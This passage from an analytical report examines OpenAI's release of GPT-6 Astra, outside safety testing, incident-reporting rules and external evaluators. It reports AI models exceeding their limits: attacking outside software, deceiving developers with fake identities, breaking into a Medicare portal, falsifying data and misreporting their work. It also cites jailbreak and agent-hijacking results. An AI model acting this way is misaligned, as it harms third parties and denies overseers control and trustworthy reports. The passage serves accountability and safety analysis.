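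This comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor. The prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had told to defeat its earlier models, and half came from attackers it had also used to train Astra. On conversations drawn from ordinary use, Astra's average cyber-safety score was 0.970, slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. An attacker can also keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would give a 59% chance of at least one success against the model alone.

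### What counted against release

The most troubling outside evidence came from AISI, which tested Astra before its release. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), such as attacking open-source software and using fake identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

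OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was far better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. Sol attacked the shortcut in about 55% of runs, and Astra in none.

AISI's fuller results, published on 28 September, reversed this ranking. The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates don't match the 12% in the system card, so AISI probably used different runs or counted differently.

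The two tests gave Astra different incentives to exceed its limits, so both results can be right. But OpenAI's result of zero can't show that Astra generally stays within its limits. The company acknowledged this on 9 September, six days after the launch, when it expanded the system card's discussion of the tests' limitations.

AISI's evidence also has a weakness, because Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. However, AISI notes that other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated. AISI had also switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so its results apply to the model rather than the filtered product.

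Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it had so little time and Astra so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on launch day that Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

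Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting the unfavourable outside findings from its launch announcement. The findings were published the same day, but deep in the system card, a long technical document.

### Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk

OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient depends mainly on tests of the whole system with filters on. The company tried known jailbreaks and variations on them, and none produced a working attack on its benchmark. But new automated searches found other jailbreaks that produced forbidden help, and OpenAI added protections against them. One measured part of this effort took about 200,000 chip-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single chip.

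Outsiders tested Astra too, but most of them examined something other than its defences against criminal hackers:

| Outside tester | What it examined | Result or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unauthorised actions, sabotage of safety research, and features that affect monitoring | Found malicious actions in simulations; no sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days of testing |
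| Irregular | Hacking ability | Large gains, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biological abilities and refusals | The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content | Estimated 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

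The four private firms, which the system card doesn't name, provided the outside evidence most relevant to cyber misuse. They had better access than ordinary users, including feedback on which layer had blocked a request. But OpenAI set the criteria for a serious jailbreak, which included how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocked and how much it weakened the model. The firms may therefore have found ways around the safeguards that didn't meet those criteria, even though the result was "None".

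OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report. The full version informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision, and the company says it contains details that attackers could use. That is a good reason to keep the design of the filters secret, but a weaker one for not saying how much risk remained. The summary shows that Astra's protections improved. It also describes three catastrophic scenarios, including the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is with the safeguards in place, so readers can't check whether the protections improved enough.

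The timing also weakens the claim. On 1 September, when OpenAI called the safeguards sufficient, it was still running a new round of red-teaming. Two days later, the system card reported that this work had validated the improvements. If the red-teaming had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a public statement just before the launch.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay in advance. OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing, but the system card includes results from AISI and none from a US agency. The public therefore can't tell what, if anything, US officials learned from testing the model themselves.

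### Wider access for defenders, and GPT-6 Cyber

After the launch, OpenAI expanded access for defenders while keeping the default restrictions. It committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for organisations such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI rated this model Critical as well, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber*, but released it much more narrowly. At first, only a limited number of vetted customers in Daybreak Red could use it, with extra identity checks and monitoring. Before the release, the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which the browser's developers have since fixed.

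Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The size of that disadvantage depends on how capable those models are. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could download a model with Astra's September abilities sometime between January and April 2027. OpenAI's restrictions may therefore give defenders only a few months, and that time is more useful if they can use Astra to fix their systems.

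### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with the model's behaviour. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new version wrote better and handled multi-step tasks with less help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

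Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model, which gives up too easily, and one that pushes through every obstacle and may exceed its authority. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for honesty about its work.

No capability threshold in the framework required this decision, but it fits OpenAI's reasoning about Astra. The company had identified unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two ways a Critical model could cause severe harm. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, worse behaviour would have weakened the case for releasing it.

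The decision shows that OpenAI will cancel a planned release over a model's behaviour, though it gave up less than it would have by withholding GPT-6 Astra, because customers already had a similar model and OpenAI could reuse the new version's base for further training. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against helping with higher-risk cyber tasks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, where most of its recent incidents had happened.

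The day after the announcement, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more independence by launching dots, always-on agents that run on the model. In the company's tests, dots exceeded the scope of their tasks in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI classed all of these violations as moderate rather than severe. It accepted some overstepping in a released product, but it hasn't published the level at which it would refuse to release one.

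### Two readings of the decision

On the favourable reading, the framework worked as intended. It gave OpenAI a public definition of Critical, and the company disclosed that Astra might meet that definition before it was sure. OpenAI then delayed the release, strengthened its safeguards and kept the strongest cyber functions from most users. When the evidence on hardened targets was mixed, it chose the stricter rating. Without a written threshold, OpenAI might have treated the same test results as a selling point.

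A critic would say that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, wrote the missing standard for safeguards and judged its own compliance with that standard. It launched the model 27 days after its first warning. The Critical rating affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but the company had said from the start that it would release the model eventually. AISI could report its findings but had no power to delay the launch, and its comparison with earlier models became public only 25 days afterward.

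The gap between 2.4% and 92% shows that the access restrictions had a large effect, which supports the favourable reading on access. It is less clear how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach and would probably have done much of the security work without a Critical threshold.

The critical reading is stronger on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI could have stated in August what rate of successful jailbreaks or unauthorised actions would stop the release. AISI's finding of malicious actions in 12% of simulated runs would then have counted as a pass or a fail, or OpenAI would have had to explain why the simulation didn't apply. Because it had set no such limit, OpenAI could publish the finding and release the model on the same day.

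## After release: incidents, reassessment and outside checks

A company's case for releasing a model depends on assumptions about the model's tools, safeguards and users, and about which other models people can get. Any of these can change after release. The EU's Code therefore requires a signatory to update its Model Report whenever it has reason to believe that its justification for the release no longer holds, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

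### What should reopen an assessment

A model can gain abilities after its release through further training, better tools or more computing power for each answer. New tools can also expose users to new attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to attackers. When it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could access and posed as the user on other websites, and testing the model without its tools would not have revealed this.

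Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters had contained a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Regular reports do little to catch such failures unless somebody also checks that the safeguards still work.

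Whether a gap overturns the original decision depends on its size. In the invented fraud example, the safeguards cut the added losses from $280 million to about $104 million, below the limit of $160 million. If a gap covered a tenth of the fraudsters' use of the model, the remaining losses would rise to about $121 million, still within the limit. If it covered a third, they would rise to about $162 million, and the company would have to restrict the model until it fixed the filter. Fraudsters who discovered the gap would also move to it, so the share of their use it covered might grow.

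Even an incident that does little damage can lead a company to reopen its assessment, because the incident may disprove an assumption the company relied on, such as that the model would stay within its permissions. The Code counts near misses for this reason.

A rival's release can change a company's risk assessment in either direction. The rival's model may give attackers a tool that works well alongside the company's own model, or it may offer the same dangerous ability without restrictions, so that the company's restrictions achieve less. The company should recalculate both the total risk and its own model's contribution to it.

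### What a company can still do

If the company hosts the model, it can start with narrow measures, such as repairing a filter or removing one tool, and then limit the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. Withdrawal stops further use, but attackers keep any instructions or details of software flaws they have already obtained. Withdrawal also disrupts customers who built products on the model, which is a reason to plan the narrower measures before launch.

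For a model with public weights, the company can stop promoting the download, withhold the next version and help likely targets strengthen their defences. With any kind of model, it can also tell people what went wrong, though late warnings are much less useful.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU's Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for reporting an incident, counted from when the company learns of it or establishes that it occurred.

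| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
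| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Serious incidents involving the model, including theft of its weights | Injury or death from theft of the weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California |

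Under the Code, the company also sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York gives companies a fifth of the time that California normally does to report an incident. But both states' definitions of an incident exclude most break-ins by an AI agent, unless someone is hurt or the damage is enormous.

### The Medicare breach

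On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

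| Period | Dates, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the notice until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, Services Australia, saw it about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. For the 83 days before the notice, OpenAI didn't warn the agency about the flaw, which a criminal could also have used. The delay also kept evidence from people judging OpenAI's other decisions. OpenAI launched Astra about three weeks after documenting the breach and a week before telling Australia, so readers of Astra's system card didn't know about a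 recent failure to control an agent.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because the company found the incident in a review of billions of test and training runs. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later, which is how the Code's reporting system works.

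If the Code's five-day deadline had applied from 12 August, the first report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before the actual notice. It might not have applied, because the deadline covers only serious breaches and ministers considered the direct impact minor. The report would also have gone to the EU's AI Office rather than to Australia. The breach injured nobody, so it probably falls outside the Californian and New York definitions too. A law would protect the victims of such incidents only if it required notice to them.

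A faster deadline also wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had documented the breach. In the Hugging Face case, people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. If the deadline is counted only from when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time, so reporting rules need to come with a duty to monitor.

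OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to notify victims and would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by creating an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model.

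### Who checks the companies' work

Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI reviewed its own records. Outside evaluators could find problems that a company misses or would rather not publish, but their access and freedom to publish vary widely.

| Outside check | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators under the EU's Code | Enough access, information and time to test the model properly | The company chooses them, but they must be qualified and independent | The company can't retaliate against good-faith testers who publish, though it can usually delay them by up to 30 business days |
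| AISI and CAISI | Early access to some models, under voluntary agreements | Government bodies that depend on the companies' cooperation | Varies; AISI published unfavourable results on Astra |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment analysis | The internal Risk Report only | A nonprofit, working on Anthropic's terms | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Offices, computers and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | A nonprofit whose access Anthropic grants | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
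| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Selected models, data, systems and staff, depending on the assessor | OpenAI agrees the scope with each one | They can publish findings, but OpenAI can request redactions |

Only the Code has legal backing among the entries in the table, and even it allows a company to go without external evaluators if the model is as safe as an earlier one or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can test frontier models well.

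Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Groups in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only group in the top tier and has had six staff inside the company since October. They can also say publicly whether they think Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as they don't reveal the redacted material.

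Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't end the inspection, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. The arrangement is far from the standards of independence for bank examiners, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

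In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months. According to ITPro, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research lab Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training runs. It will also publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a consultant.

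Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. Transluce, for example, can access only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), if Apollo is approached by an employee who isn't on the approved list, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule will discourage the employees who most need to speak privately. But Mowshowitz quotes terms that let Apollo disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee said and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

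Even evaluators with broad access may not have time to use it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the AI agents they relied on often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving a few people employee-level access will not be enough if they have to search billions of runs with unreliable tools.

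Outside testing also creates risks. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that some agents in AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access and to require good security from evaluators, but not to decide which employees the evaluators may meet.

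### When reviewers disagreed

METR has challenged Anthropic's reasoning more than once without rejecting its conclusion about the overall risk. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

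On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have used all of it when deciding whether to release the model.

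The next reviews concerned Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

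In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research, and criticised what the company had told the public. Anthropic's published report described the acceleration from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions fit the estimate, but "not yet" gives the impression that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of two when it considered that plausible.

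Only a reviewer with access to the private version could have found this difference. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up, which would increase the risk. That argument applies to research methods, but it is a weaker reason for leaving a company's own doubts about its estimate out of the public version.

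Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request its own external review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would still depend on company data, but the executives whose decision was under review wouldn't choose the reviewer.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

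Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
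| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The median company could therefore triple its score without inventing any new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none described a way to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

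These scores measure how closely each document matches one organisation's ideal. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose staff helped write the original proposal and the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Other assessments rank the companies differently. The AI Lab Watch index gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, partly because it covered more than the frameworks. The study's finding that most promises are vague is easier to check than its exact percentages, because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

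The study also predates Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, so the 34% applies to a policy no longer in force. A good score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises, or that its thresholds are low enough to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with careful internal practices and little documentation could score worse than one that writes good promises and ignores them.

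### Whether companies kept their promises

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI broke its framework's commitment to share test results when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds. xAI removed them from the final version in August, after Grok 4's performance on hacking tests had exceeded the draft's limits.

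OpenAI didn't disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Withholding the information didn't necessarily break a written commitment, but the incident closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face and could have served as a warning.

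Anthropic failed to deliver a protection during its eleven-month filter gap, though it disclosed the failure. The company's account of incidents can also change. Mowshowitz repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming cases of hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that explanation.

These cases can't show how often companies break their commitments, because outsiders see only the lapses that a company, a reporter or a reviewer reveals. Anthropic may look worse for having disclosed its gap than a company that never checked. Reviews that examine several companies in the same way would give a fairer comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally.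 METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

### Do assessments change decisions?

Critics suspect that companies decide to release a model and then write an assessment to justify it. Anthropic's February report on automated research partly fits this description, because the case METR found inadequate reached the conclusion required for release. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points but doesn't change its conclusions.

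The best evidence against the critics comes from decisions in which a company gave up something. Amodei, replying to Calvin, cited Anthropic's delay of Mythos and its aggressive biological filters, which also block some legitimate work. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in such decisions, but thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases, some of them not obvious to the public. OpenAI's delay and restriction of Astra are hard to count as evidence for the same reason, because the Hugging Face breach had already given the company reasons to tighten security.

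These cases show that assessments can affect releases. Claude Opus 4 got stronger protections because Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and most users can't access Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Critics can still argue that assessments change the timing and terms of a release much more often than they prevent one. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but because of the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold, and it released a successor within two months.

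Outsiders would need to know what a company planned before the tests and what it changed afterwards. The EU's Model Reports should contain some of this, but companies don't have to publish them in full.
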